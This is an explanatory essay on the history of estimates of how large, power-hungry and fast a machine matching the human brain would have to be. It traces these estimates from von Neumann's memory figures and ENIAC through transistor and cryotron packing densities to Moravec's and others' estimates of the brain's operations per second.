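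Von Neumann wrote that the brain's advantage over computers in memory was not unreasonably larger than its advantage in switching parts. But by his figures, the brain had about a million times as many switching parts as a computer of the time and at least 280 trillion times as much memory, since those computers stored 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits. He was more cautious about where the brain's memory was, which he said might be in the thresholds at which cells fire, in their connections, in the genes or in the chemistry of the body. He thought that scientists knew no more about this than the Greeks who had placed the mind in the diaphragm.

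In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used what people can be shown to remember to estimate human memory at only about 10⁹ bits. At von Neumann's allowance of 6.45 bits per typed character, that is 155 million characters, or a few hundred long novels.

These estimates assume similar lifetimes, so they differ almost entirely in how much the brain stores each second. McCulloch allowed up to 10,000 bits a second and von Neumann 140 billion. Landauer's total, spread over sixty years, is half a bit a second. His approach has the advantage of being based on what people can recall or recognise, whereas von Neumann had no evidence that most of the signals he counted leave a lasting mark. But his estimate could still understate the storage a machine would need, because people may know things that no test reveals, and a memory that can find a face from a few notes of music may have to store the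 same facts in several places.

### Storing a lifetime in ENIACs

Converting these memory estimates into physical sizes requires choosing a way to store a bit. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann pointed out that it took all of ENIAC to handle 20 numbers of ten digits each, which he put at about 700 bits. ENIAC's cabinets occupied 65 cubic metres, so each bit took up 93 litres, about the volume of a small refrigerator. Multiplying that volume by the memory estimates gives the results below. This is a modern calculation that neither McCulloch nor von Neumann did in these works.

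| Estimate | Bits | Volume at ENIAC's 93 litres a bit | Comparable object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ | 0.093 km³ | 93 Empire State Buildings |
| McCulloch | 10¹³ | 930 km³ | a cube nearly 10 km on a side |
| von Neumann | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ km³ | slightly larger than the Moon |
| von Foerster | 10²¹ | 9.3 × 10¹⁰ km³ | one and a half times the planet Mercury |

McCulloch's snapshots would fill a block that covers the area of a city and is taller than Mount Everest. Von Neumann's lifetime of impressions would need a machine larger than the Moon, and von Foerster's traces would need one the size of a small planet.

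The conversion overstates the space ENIAC needed for storage because it counts every cabinet, including those for arithmetic and control. At ten tubes a digit, only about 2,000 of ENIAC's roughly 20,000 tubes stored digits. If only those count, every volume in the table falls to a tenth, and von Foerster's planet shrinks to less than half the volume of the Moon.

A ball of ENIACs large enough to match von Neumann's estimate of the brain's memory would also be very hot. ENIAC drew more than 200 watts for each bit it held, and the ball could lose that heat only by radiating it into space. Its surface would have to be about 12,000 degrees Celsius, roughly twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

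### Memory without tubes

ENIAC was a poor guide to the size of a memory even in the 1940s. It kept its working numbers in flip-flops, which are pairs of vacuum tubes that hold each other on or off. Flip-flops are fast, but they use up tubes that could be computing. McCulloch said in 1949 that an engineer could build a memory from them, "only it would cost too much in space and energy." He listed other methods, including sound waves in a tank, magnetised wire and punched cards.

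The machines von Neumann described in his book had made this change. They had about 10,000 switching parts, half as many as ENIAC, and stored 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits. Some kept the bits as spots of charge inside a cathode-ray tube, as used in early televisions. Others used magnetic cores, small rings that stay magnetised in one direction or the other. Neither method needs a pair of tubes for every bit. Because a memory made of switches needs so many of them, von Neumann thought it unlikely that the brain stored what it knew mainly in the activity of its nerve cells.

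If one of these machines took up as much room per switching part as ENIAC did, a version with 10,000 parts would fill about 32 cubic metres. If it stored a million bits, each bit would take up 32 cubic centimetres, or about two tablespoons. That is nearly 3,000 times less space per bit than in ENIAC, even counting the machine's arithmetic and control circuits. At that size, von Neumann's 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits would fill a ball about 260 kilometres across, the size of a large asteroid.

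Magnetic tape was more compact still. In the mid-1950s, a standard IBM reel held 2,400 feet of half-inch tape, which stored 200 six-bit characters per inch. With no gaps between blocks of data, a reel could store about 35 million bits. It was 10.5 inches across and about an inch thick, so its volume was 1.4 litres, about the same as a human brain's.

| Estimate | Reels of tape | Volume of the reels |
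|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 29 | 40 litres |
| McCulloch | 290,000 | 400 m³ |
| von Neumann | 8 trillion | 11 km³ |
| von Foerster | 29 trillion | 40 km³ |

Tape uses no power in storage, and the memory Landauer estimated would fit in a suitcase of it. McCulloch's estimate would require less than a third of the room that IBM had built for the SSEC. Von Neumann's would require a cube of tape a little over 2 kilometres on a side, rather than something larger than the Moon.

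These volumes are for storage alone. A tape drive of the period moved tape at about 75 inches a second, so reaching the far end of a reel took more than six minutes once someone had found and mounted it. To match a person, who recognises a face in well under a second, the machine would need its memories on cores or some other fast store, and the volume would rise again. A magnetic drum, such as those in Harvard's Mark III, falls between tape and cores. The size of a brain-sized memory in the 1950s depended heavily on how quickly the machine had to find things, and none of the estimates in bits included that speed.

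### The source of the planet claim

The claim that scientists of the 1950s expected an artificial brain to be as large as a planet has no clear source. McCulloch estimated that a machine with as many relays as a brain would need a building to house it, but he gave no size for one that could store his snapshots. Von Neumann compared the memories of brains and computers in bits but did not convert the difference into a volume.

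A reader could have derived the estimate of a moon-sized machine from two figures in *The Computer & the Brain*. Von Neumann gives a lifetime total of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, and three pages later he remarks that ENIAC, with its 22,000 tubes, had stored only a few hundred bits. But he cited ENIAC as an example of a method that designers had abandoned, and he gave figures for newer machines later in the same paragraph. The Army had switched ENIAC off in 1955, three years before the book came out.

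The planet-sized computer may have come from a lecture or newspaper story of the period, or it may be a later exaggeration of McCulloch's building-sized one. Without a dated statement, it is safer to say that the period's numbers imply a computer the size of a planet than that its scientists predicted one.

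## Transistors and packing density: the estimates of the late 1950s and 1960s

Once transistors began to replace tubes, writers on the artificial brain worried less about how large a building the machine would need and more about how many parts engineers could fit into a cubic foot. The American science writer D. S. Halacy gave the fullest popular account of this change in *Computers* (1962). He wrote that early design efforts had led to plans for a machine about the size of the Pentagon, with its own Niagara for power and cooling. He named no designer, and the description looks like McCulloch's building and waterfall, with the Pentagon as the building. He then turned to packing density, in which the brain was far ahead of any machine.

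### Ten billion neurons in a grapefruit

Halacy put 10 billion neurons in a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, the size of a grapefruit, and correctly gave the density as 10 million neurons per cubic centimetre. He then said that a trillion would fit in a cubic foot, but a cubic foot is 28,317 cubic centimetres, so his own figures give about 280 billion, less than a third of that. Earlier in the book he had put the brain's density at 100 billion parts per cubic foot, which is only about a third of what his figures give. The trillion happens to be closer to the modern value of about 1.8 trillion per cubic foot, based on 86 billion neurons in 1,350 cubic centimetres.

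Halacy gave three densities for machines. A million components per cubic foot was news in 1962, and engineers hoped to reach about 3.5 million with metal films cooled in liquid helium. People were also talking of 100 billion within ten years. Halacy said a machine that dense would be only about ten times as bulky as the brain, but with the corrected figure it would be less than three times as bulky.

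The table shows how much room 10 billion parts, one for each neuron, would take up at each density. It also includes ENIAC and a design from 1960 that Halacy did not mention.

| Hardware | Parts per cubic foot | Volume of 10 billion parts |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, in its cabinets | 9 | 32 million m³ |
| Dense electronics of 1962 | 1 million | 280 m³ |
| Supercooled films, hoped for | 3.5 million | 81 m³ |
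| Forecast for about 1972 | 100 billion | 2.8 litres |
| Brain, from Halacy's figures | 280 billion | 1 litre |
| Shoulders's design of 1960 | 170 trillion | 1.6 cm³ |

### A house that needs a power station

At a million parts per cubic foot, the machine would be the size of a small house. This estimate, made thirteen years after McCulloch's speech, also assumed one part per neuron, but the machine would be more than 100,000 times smaller than one built like ENIAC.

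The transistor alone accounts for little of this. Time's *Beyond the Transistor* described a Texas Instruments microcircuit as a thousandth the size of a similar tube circuit and a hundredth the size of a transistor circuit. By that comparison, changing from tubes to separate transistors made a circuit only ten times smaller. That would reduce the 32 million cubic metres of ENIAC cabinets to 3.2 million, about one and a half times the volume of the Pentagon.

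The physicist Richard Feynman also used the Pentagon as a comparison. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk from December 1959, Feynman (1960) said that a computer with enough elements to recognise a face as easily as a person does might have to be that large. He added that there might not be enough germanium in the world for its transistors, and that it would need the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American power producer. Feynman's and Halacy's transistor machines differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, though the two descriptions are less than three years apart, because Feynman was thinking of the room-sized computers then in use, while Halacy's million per cubic foot described the densest electronics anyone could show.

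Feynman's main practical objection was that signals cannot travel faster than light. The Pentagon is about 450 metres across at its widest, so a signal would need at least 1.5 microseconds to cross it. This delay would not stop the machine from keeping up with a brain, because a nerve cell takes about 500 microseconds to respond. But it would waste the speed of the switches, the fastest of which then worked in billionths of a second.

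ENIAC used 7.5 watts per switching part, and Halacy allowed a tenth of a watt for a transistor. Power per part had therefore fallen by a factor of 75, while volume per part had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. At a tenth of a watt each, 10 billion transistors would draw a gigawatt, the output of a large power station and about a third of what Niagara Falls could supply.

One reason is geometry, since a part that is fifty times smaller in each direction takes up 125,000 times less room. Its power use depends on the current and voltage it needs, which do not fall just because engineers pack the parts closer together. The transistor had no heater to power, unlike the tube, but it still needed enough current to switch quickly and send a signal down a wire.

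The cost had barely changed. At Halacy's price of $2 per transistor, 10 billion would cost $20 billion, not counting the work of connecting them. Makers still had to test, handle and solder each transistor separately, and a smaller part is no easier to handle. The smallest hardware was also the most expensive. According to the Computer History Museum's *All Semiconductor "Solid Circuit" is Demonstrated*, Texas Instruments began selling its first commercial integrated circuit in March 1960 for $450. It was a flip-flop, which stores a single bit, and its hand-attached wires made it impractical to produce in quantity. Ten billion of them would have cost $4.5 trillion, about eight times the annual output of the American economy.

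*Microelectronics Circa 1963* (1963), an article in Electronics World by an employee of the chip maker Fairchild, explained that military and space programmes wanted small, light and reliable circuits, while the public wanted cheap ones. The early customers were willing to pay high prices, and missile builders had good reason to, even to save a few pounds of weight. The article predicted that prices would fall later, because Fairchild could make 60 to 100 circuits on one slice of silicon and treat dozens of slices together in a furnace.

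### Switches in liquid helium

The supercooled films in Halacy's account came from the work of Dudley Buck, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero, and a strong enough magnetic field brings it back. *The Cryotron* describes a switch Buck made using this effect, with a fine control wire wound around a straight wire about an inch long. The straight wire had no resistance until a current in the winding created a magnetic field that restored it. One current could therefore control another without a heater or a semiconductor.

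Buck had worked on Whirlwind, a tube computer that filled 2,500 square feet. MIT Technology Review's *The tiny switch that almost made it big* quotes his hope that "a large-scale digital computer can be made to occupy one cubic foot." Computers of the mid-1950s had about 10,000 switching parts. If Buck meant a machine of that kind, his cubic foot would have held a hundredth of the number of parts that Halacy described as news in 1962.

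To pack cryotrons more tightly, Buck and his colleague Kenneth Shoulders switched from winding wires to depositing thin films of lead and tin separated by insulating layers, according to APS's *MIT introduces the first cryotron*. Halacy printed a photograph of a film circuit beside one of a cat's brain and noted that the switches were about as far apart as the nerve cells. Yet he expected such films to reach only 1/80,000 of the brain's density. A whole machine can't match the close spacing on one small film because it also needs supports, connections and room for the coolant.

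The 81 cubic metres in the table, the volume of a large room, would not include the refrigerators. Thermodynamics requires at least 70 watts of power to remove one watt of heat at the temperature of liquid helium, and real refrigerators need several times more. Cryotrons would have had to give off very little heat for the refrigeration to be worthwhile. Buck died in 1959, and silicon circuits overtook his cryotron during the 1960s.

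The idea appeared in *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial about a computer built to instructions from space. In dialogue quoted on the web page *The Computer*, a scientist says that its memory has six supercooled cores, each a three-metre cube, and that it is much bigger than a human brain. *The Computer* estimates that the cores contain 40 trillion cells. That works out to 7 billion per cubic foot, about 2,000 times the density Halacy thought supercooled films might reach. The page also says the comparison would be much closer if the writers had counted synapses, since a brain has at least 100 trillion of them.

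### A hundred billion parts in a cubic inch

Shoulders made a far bolder proposal after moving to the Stanford Research Institute in California. In *On microelectronic components, interconnections, and system fabrication* (1960), presented that May at the Western Joint Computer Conference, he thought his methods might eventually produce a data-processing system of one cubic inch with 10¹¹ active components. Each component would have a space about five thousandths of a millimetre across. The components would be packed about 600 times as densely as neurons in the brain, by Halacy's figures.

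By 1960, an artificial brain could, on paper, be well under the volume of a wristwatch. With one component for each of 10 billion neurons, Shoulders's system would have filled a tenth of a cubic inch, though his abstract did not compare it with a brain.

The switch was a kind of vacuum tube without the hot electrode. A strong electric field would pull electrons out of cold metal through quantum tunnelling, which lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Without a heater, the device could be microscopic. He estimated that it would switch in a ten-billionth of a second. Light travels 3 centimetres in that time, slightly more than the width of the cubic inch, so signal delay would hardly have slowed it.

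He planned to make the parts by machining thin films. An electron beam would draw a protective pattern on a film, and a beam of molecules would then etch away the uncovered areas. He expected to control details a few hundred angstroms (a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre) wide.

The components could not have run at the full estimated speed when packed at the full estimated density, because they would have produced too much heat. Cold cathodes of this kind later needed up to about 100 volts. If each of the 10¹¹ components moved just one electron through 100 volts every time it switched, and all of them switched at the speed Shoulders estimated, the cubic inch would give off 16 kilowatts. A real switch would have to move many more electrons. At the pace of nerve cells, a few hundred operations a second, the heat would be negligible, so the design might have matched a brain's switching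 without melting, but it could not have run ten million times as fast.

The idea interested people who were thinking about artificial intelligence, and McCulloch and a co-editor included Shoulders's paper in their 1962 book *Aspects of the Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody built the computer, but at the same institute Charles Spindt developed the cold cathodes into arrays of tiny metal cones, each in its own hole in a solid film. Von Neumann had argued that tubes could not shrink because vibration would push their metal parts together. Cones fixed to a solid base largely avoid that problem, but gas in the vacuum changes how well their tips emit electrons, and a surge of current can destroy them.

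*The incredible shrinking panel display*, SRI's own history, is too generous in crediting this work with giving the world flat screens. Several companies developed displays from Spindt's cathodes after 1985, but ordinary laptops and televisions use liquid crystals or light-emitting diodes. Shoulders's more lasting contribution was to the use of electron beams for drawing fine patterns, a technique chip makers later used to produce the masks for their circuits.

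### Cans, circuit boards and wires

A density figure can describe a bare circuit, a circuit in its case or a complete machine, and these differ greatly. Fairchild sold its circuits in metal cans 0.3 inches across and 0.2 inches high. One type contained 9 transistors and 14 resistors on a piece of silicon 0.07 inches square. If the silicon was 0.01 inches thick, the can took up nearly 300 times as much space as the silicon.

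Packed in rows with their sides touching, these cans would hold about 2.2 million parts per cubic foot. The figure of over a million in Electronics World therefore left about half the space for boards and wiring, which seems reasonable. But that figure counted resistors as parts, so a machine with 10 billion transistors and the same proportion of transistors to other parts would need nearly 26 billion parts. It would fill more than 700 cubic metres, two and a half times the volume of Halacy's house.

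Complete computers shrank much less than their circuits. The same article describes the Martac 420, a missile-checking computer that used integrated circuits for its logic. The change reduced the number of parts from 20,000 to 5,000. Although the circuits were a hundred times smaller, the computer shrank only to three-eighths of its former size, presumably because so much of the rest of the machine remained.

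The forecast of 100 billion parts per cubic foot by about 1972 failed for similar reasons. In February 1970, Scientific American's *Large-Scale Integration in Electronics* reported circuits with more than 1,000 transistors in a square a tenth of an inch on a side. Reaching 100 billion per cubic foot would require stacking nearly 600 layers of these squares per inch, with no room for cases, connections or cooling. A typical plastic case of the time measured about 3/4 by 1/4 by 1/8 inch. Cases of that size, packed solid with 1,000 transistors in each, would give about 70 million per cubic foot, less than a thousandth of the forecast. That was still a great advance on 1962. The 10 billion transistors would have fitted into about 4 cubic metres, not counting the space needed to connect them.

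The connections could easily take up more room than the parts. McCulloch had allowed a large neuron as many as a thousand incoming nerve endings, which makes 10 trillion wires for the whole machine. If each wire were as thin as a hair, a tenth of a millimetre across with its insulation, and averaged only 10 centimetres long, the wires alone would fill nearly 8,000 cubic metres, or 28 houses. Wires that ran at random from one part of the machine to another would have to be longer, which would make the machine bigger and the wires longer still, until it reached about 12 million cubic metres, the volume of a dozen Empire State Buildings. The first estimate is fairer because most connections in a brain are short, but even there the wires take up so much room that the volume of the transistors hardly matters.

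Printed wiring saved space, but wires on the same surface cannot cross without touching. The engineering journal of the telecommunications company ITT (1966) reported that connecting any number of integrated circuits on one surface was possible in theory but impractical. Using two surfaces joined at chosen points did work. ITT's engineers were wiring ordinary circuit cards, which had far fewer than a thousand connections for each switch.

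Very thin wires also waste power. Shoulders pointed out that a wire's cross-section shrinks rapidly when engineers scale a circuit down, so the losses rise. He wanted components that could work with very small currents, unless the whole system was cold enough for its wires to lose their resistance.

### Heat, faults and memory

Halacy's density and power figures can hardly describe the same hardware. A million transistors per cubic foot, each using a tenth of a watt, would give off 100 kilowatts per cubic foot. Each litre of the house-sized machine would give off 3.5 kilowatts, enough to bring a litre of cold water to the boil in about a minute and a half. Cooling the machine with water that warmed by 10 degrees Celsius would take 24 tonnes of water a second, and Halacy's density leaves no room for the pipes.

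Packing the same transistors more tightly makes the heat problem worse, because the total heat stays the same while the space shrinks. At 100 billion transistors per cubic foot, the gigawatt would come from less than 3 litres, and each litre would give off about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of a nuclear power reactor's core. A machine that small could work only if each part used millions of times less power. Halacy knew how large the gap was, and put the brain's power at 10 watts, or a billionth of a watt per neuron.

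The need to tolerate faulty parts would also add to the volume. If a machine needs every part to work, its reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities, so three parts that are each 90 percent reliable give only a 73 percent chance of success. Halacy reported that parts for the Minuteman missile had to be 99.9993 percent reliable. Among 10 billion parts of that quality, about 70,000 would fail. The brain keeps working despite faulty cells, and Halacy hoped that copying its network would lead to machines more reliable than their parts. Such machines would need spare parts, which would take up more space.

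Halacy's estimate of a house-sized computer also excluded memory. He put the brain's lifetime memory at 2 × 10²⁰ bits, close to von Neumann's total. At one part per bit and a million parts per cubic foot, that memory would fill a cube nearly 18 kilometres on a side.

Feynman showed how small the laws of physics would allow storage to be. He allowed about 100 atoms for each bit and found that all the world's books would fit into a speck of dust. At the same density, Halacy's 2 × 10²⁰ bits would fit into a cube about 7 millimetres wide. Feynman was describing what was possible in principle, and he said that electron microscopes were not yet good enough to read such small writing.

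### Artificial neurons and the amoeba

Some engineers were designing devices to imitate the neuron itself instead of replacing it with a single switch. Halacy described several of these devices under the heading of bionics, the use of biology in designing machines. The Artron, short for artificial neuron, contained logic circuits that learned, through reward and punishment, when to pass on a signal. The neuristor imitated the axon, and the memistor used a chemical change to store what it had learned. MIND, another artificial neuron, was made of magnetic cores.

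The best-known learning machine was Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to identify letters after being shown each one fifteen times, with corrections. It had 400 photocells for an eye and 512 "association units", each with ten inputs. Matching the brain's 10 billion neurons would take about 20 million of these machines, and each unit would still have only a hundredth of the inputs that McCulloch had allowed.

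An artificial neuron made of several parts costs more and takes up more room than a single transistor. Halacy said that building a brain from early artificial neurons might double the national debt, which was about $300 billion in 1962. That implies $30 a neuron, the price of fifteen transistors. At fifteen transistors per neuron, the machine would also fill fifteen small houses instead of one and use fifteen gigawatts instead of one. Bionics researchers dreamed of a neuron for one cent. Halacy calculated that even at that price, a billion of them, enough for a tenth of a brain, would cost $10 million. McCulloch had put the price of a natural neuron at a hundredth of a cent.

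By 1965 the comparison between neurons and switches was losing favour. *The Cybernated Generation*, Time's cover story on computers that year, reported that most scientists thought people had made too much of it in the early days. A Honeywell expert named Bloch granted "a crude similarity" but put the machine "at about the level of an amoeba." McCulloch's comparison with a flatworm was based on the number of parts, but Bloch's must have been about what the machine could do, because an amoeba is a single cell and has no neurons.

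Counting switching speed as well as parts would have led to the opposite conclusion. Halacy thought electronic switches were perhaps 100,000 times faster than neurons. If each transistor did the work of 100,000 neurons, 100,000 transistors would equal a brain. The airlines' new reservation system already had half a million, enough for five brains by this measure, but nobody thought it was as intelligent as five people.

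Time also reported that each neuron communicates with others by as many as several hundred routes and is "itself like a computer". Herbert Teager, a physicist at MIT, predicted that people would one day laugh at the idea of a machine with humanlike intelligence, as they laugh at Descartes for placing the mind in the pineal gland. Neither Teager nor Bloch gave a size for the machine, but it would be much larger if it needed a computer for each neuron. Khambata's *Introduction to Integrated Semiconductor Circuits* (1963) described a UNIVAC missile-guidance computer that weighed less than 17 pounds and took up less than 0.2 cubic feet. Ten billion computers of about that size, one for each neuron, would fill 57 Empire State Buildings, nearly twice the volume of the ENIAC cabinets in the tube-era calculation.

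That is the most extreme reading of the claim, since a fast computer could simulate many neurons in turn. How many depends on how much calculation one neuron's behaviour requires, which cannot be determined by counting parts.

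## From counting parts to counting operations: the brain's computing power, 1970s to the present

By the 1970s, electronic switches were so much faster than neurons that it made little sense to give each neuron its own switch. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can change state about once a millisecond. An ordinary logic gate could then change state in ten billionths of a second, so 400,000 gates could make as many changes per second as all those neurons. Moravec thought that a million gates of a newer kind that used less power, backed by a trillion bits of slower memory, might match a brain while using no more power than a brain does.

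Nobody knew how to connect such gates, and Moravec's own computer showed how much that mattered. He worked at Stanford on a PDP-10, the standard machine in artificial intelligence laboratories. A processor like it with 100,000 switching devices, all changing state as often as they could, would do a fortieth of the brain's switching. But the PDP-10 carried out one instruction at a time, about a million a second. Counting only the results that a program could use, Moravec rated it at less than a four-millionth of a brain. Comparing the brain with a computer therefore required an estimate of the brain's speed in units that programmers could also apply to computers.

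### A million PDP-10s

Moravec tried two ways of getting that speed. One came from information theory:

> computing power = log₂ (number of possible next states) ÷ time per step

In a millionth of a second the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per step and 27 million bits a second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, so he cut this to 8.5 million. He treated each neuron as either firing or not firing, which is one bit every millisecond, so forty billion neurons produce 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. He called this about a million times the computer's maximum, though by his figures the ratio is nearly five million.

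The other way began with Moravec's work on vision, when he was trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) reports that his program needed several minutes for each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, each of roughly a million points. Moravec judged the visual cortex thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each picture. The human visual system would then perform 10,000 of these whole-picture operations a second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a programmable computer does not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

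Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even on a machine a billion times as powerful. He pointed out that, by Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force method of seeing, he could demonstrate it on a PDP-10, even if it ran slowly.

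This is a good objection to the claim that speed was the main thing missing, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how large a machine must be to see as fast as a person. Moravec answered the general point years later in *Ripples and Puddles*. He granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

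### Moravec's retina

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988). Engineers understood the work of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, better than that of any other part of the nervous system, and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec set out the method again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

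About a million fibres leave the retina, and each signals whether the light in one small patch of the image differs from the light nearby or has just changed. Moravec counted each signal as one detection of an edge or a movement, and estimated that each fibre carried ten a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection.

> 1 million fibres × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

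The figure of 100 instructions per point agrees fairly well with his work in the 1970s. At a million instructions per second, a PDP-10 that spends 160 seconds on a million points uses 160 instructions per point.

Moravec's last step multiplies the retina's work by the size of the brain relative to the retina. His total for the whole brain rose from 10¹³ operations a second in 1988 to 10¹⁴ in 1998, although he put the retina at a billion operations a second both times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says that he scaled up by the number of neurons in the 1980s and switched to volume in the 1990s, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

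His explanation doesn't quite fit the numbers. He said the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the 1988 total 10¹². To get 10¹³ he needed a ratio of 10,000, which is ten times the neuron ratio and a tenth of the volume ratio he later used.

The volume ratio is a bigger problem, because Moravec underestimated the retina's volume. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and averages about a quarter of a millimetre thick, so its volume is roughly 0.27 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only about 5,500 times as large. With that ratio, his method gives about 5 × 10¹² operations a second, half his 1988 figure and a twentieth of his 1998 one.

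Moravec supported the larger figure with a chess match. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of 100 million MIPS. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, though in *Power and Presence* he added that hardly anyone else could. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the match rules out very little. If the brain did 10¹³ operations a second, Kasparov would have needed 30 percent of it for chess, and if it did 10¹⁷, he would have needed a thirty-thousandth.

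He also compared speed with memory. Computers that people find comfortable to use have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the ratio reflects what customers want from a computer, so it is weak evidence about neurons.

The totals also changed when other writers repeated them. John Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, an internet newsgroup post, cited *Mind Children* for 10¹⁴ bits a second and assumed that one floating-point operation produces 64 bits. By that conversion, a brain needs only about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or some 7,800 of the new 200-megaflop Motorola chips he had read about. Many comparisons between estimates ignore the fact that a bit, an instruction and a floating-point operation represent different amounts of work.

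### Counting signals at synapses

Most other writers ignored what the brain's circuits do and counted the signals that pass through them:

> operations a second = number of synapses × signals a second at each synapse × operations per signal

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten signals a second to get 10¹⁶ signals a second. Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of calculation for the Ricoh neural computer in 1992 and reused his numbers in a 1999 book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals a second at each synapse, with five bits per signal. He gave the result as 10¹⁷, though the exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

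Carlsmith collected about a dozen calculations of this type. Robert Freitas published the lowest estimate in 1996. He assumed 10 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, counted one bit per signal, and then packed the bits into 64-bit words, as a supercomputer does.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals a second | Work per signal | Total a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, 64 bits to an operation | about 10¹² |
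| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 operation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | about 100 to 200 | 1,000 operations | about 10¹⁹ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten million, although both writers used the same formula. Kurzweil's large 2005 figure comes almost entirely from allowing 1,000 calculations for each signal, to cover interactions between signals in a neuron's branches. This raised his earlier total about a thousandfold. He meant the larger figure for a simulation good enough to reproduce a particular person. In the same book he estimated 10¹⁴ from a program that imitates how the brain locates sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement.

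The assumed firing rate can change the estimate just as much. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per signal, the brain does 10¹³ operations a second if each synapse receives a signal every ten seconds, and 10¹⁶ if each receives 100 signals a second. Carlsmith listed the V100, a processor, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In raw speed, a tenth of a V100 would match the lower estimate and a hundred V100s would match the higher.

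Low estimates of the brain's average firing rate are closer to the truth. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and electrodes tend to pick up the most active ones, but firing takes energy, which limits the average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the human cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Carlsmith therefore used 0.1 to 1 signal a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second across all the brain's synapses.

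At those rates, Moravec's method and the synapse method give much closer totals. When Bostrom compared them in 1998, the synapse total was about a thousand times Moravec's retina-based total. He attributed the gap to redundancy, with the brain using many neurons for work that a good program could do with little computation. Much of the gap came from the assumption of 100 signals a second. With one signal a second, his formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which is 25 times Moravec's total.

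A low firing rate saves work only if the computer can skip inactive synapses. Many simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With steps of a millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, a thousand to ten thousand times the number of signals. Carlsmith regarded the extra updates as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's work requires, but a machine built from ordinary processors still has to perform them.

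### What the brain's energy allows

Merkle used energy to check the synapse count. A nerve impulse moves along an insulated axon by jumping between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which behaves like a small capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it:

> energy per jump = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads × (0.11 volts)² = about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

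He put the brain's total power at 25 watts and assumed that 10 watts went into useful signalling, enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

To turn jumps into synapse operations, he needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise a picture in about a tenth of a second. Each synapse delays the signal by a millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row in that time. It also travels about 100 millimetres, which gives one synapse per millimetre. At that spacing, one jump equals one operation, so the limit is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a fifth of what he got by counting synapses.

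Merkle's calculation follows a single path through the brain and leaves out the branches. A thin axon in the cortex has about 200 synapses per millimetre, and one impulse can reach all of them. Most of these axons have no insulation, so an impulse uses roughly ten times as much energy per millimetre. Together the two corrections raise his figure about twentyfold, to 4 × 10¹⁶, so the original is a reasonable estimate but not an upper limit.

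Merkle also tried the retina method. He assumed 100 calculations a second for each fibre, compared with Moravec's ten, and so estimated that the retina performs 10¹⁰ operations a second. Estimates in his sources ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² neurons for the brain, making the brain 100 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. He multiplied the retina's rate by this ratio to get 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. Considering all three methods, he concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second.

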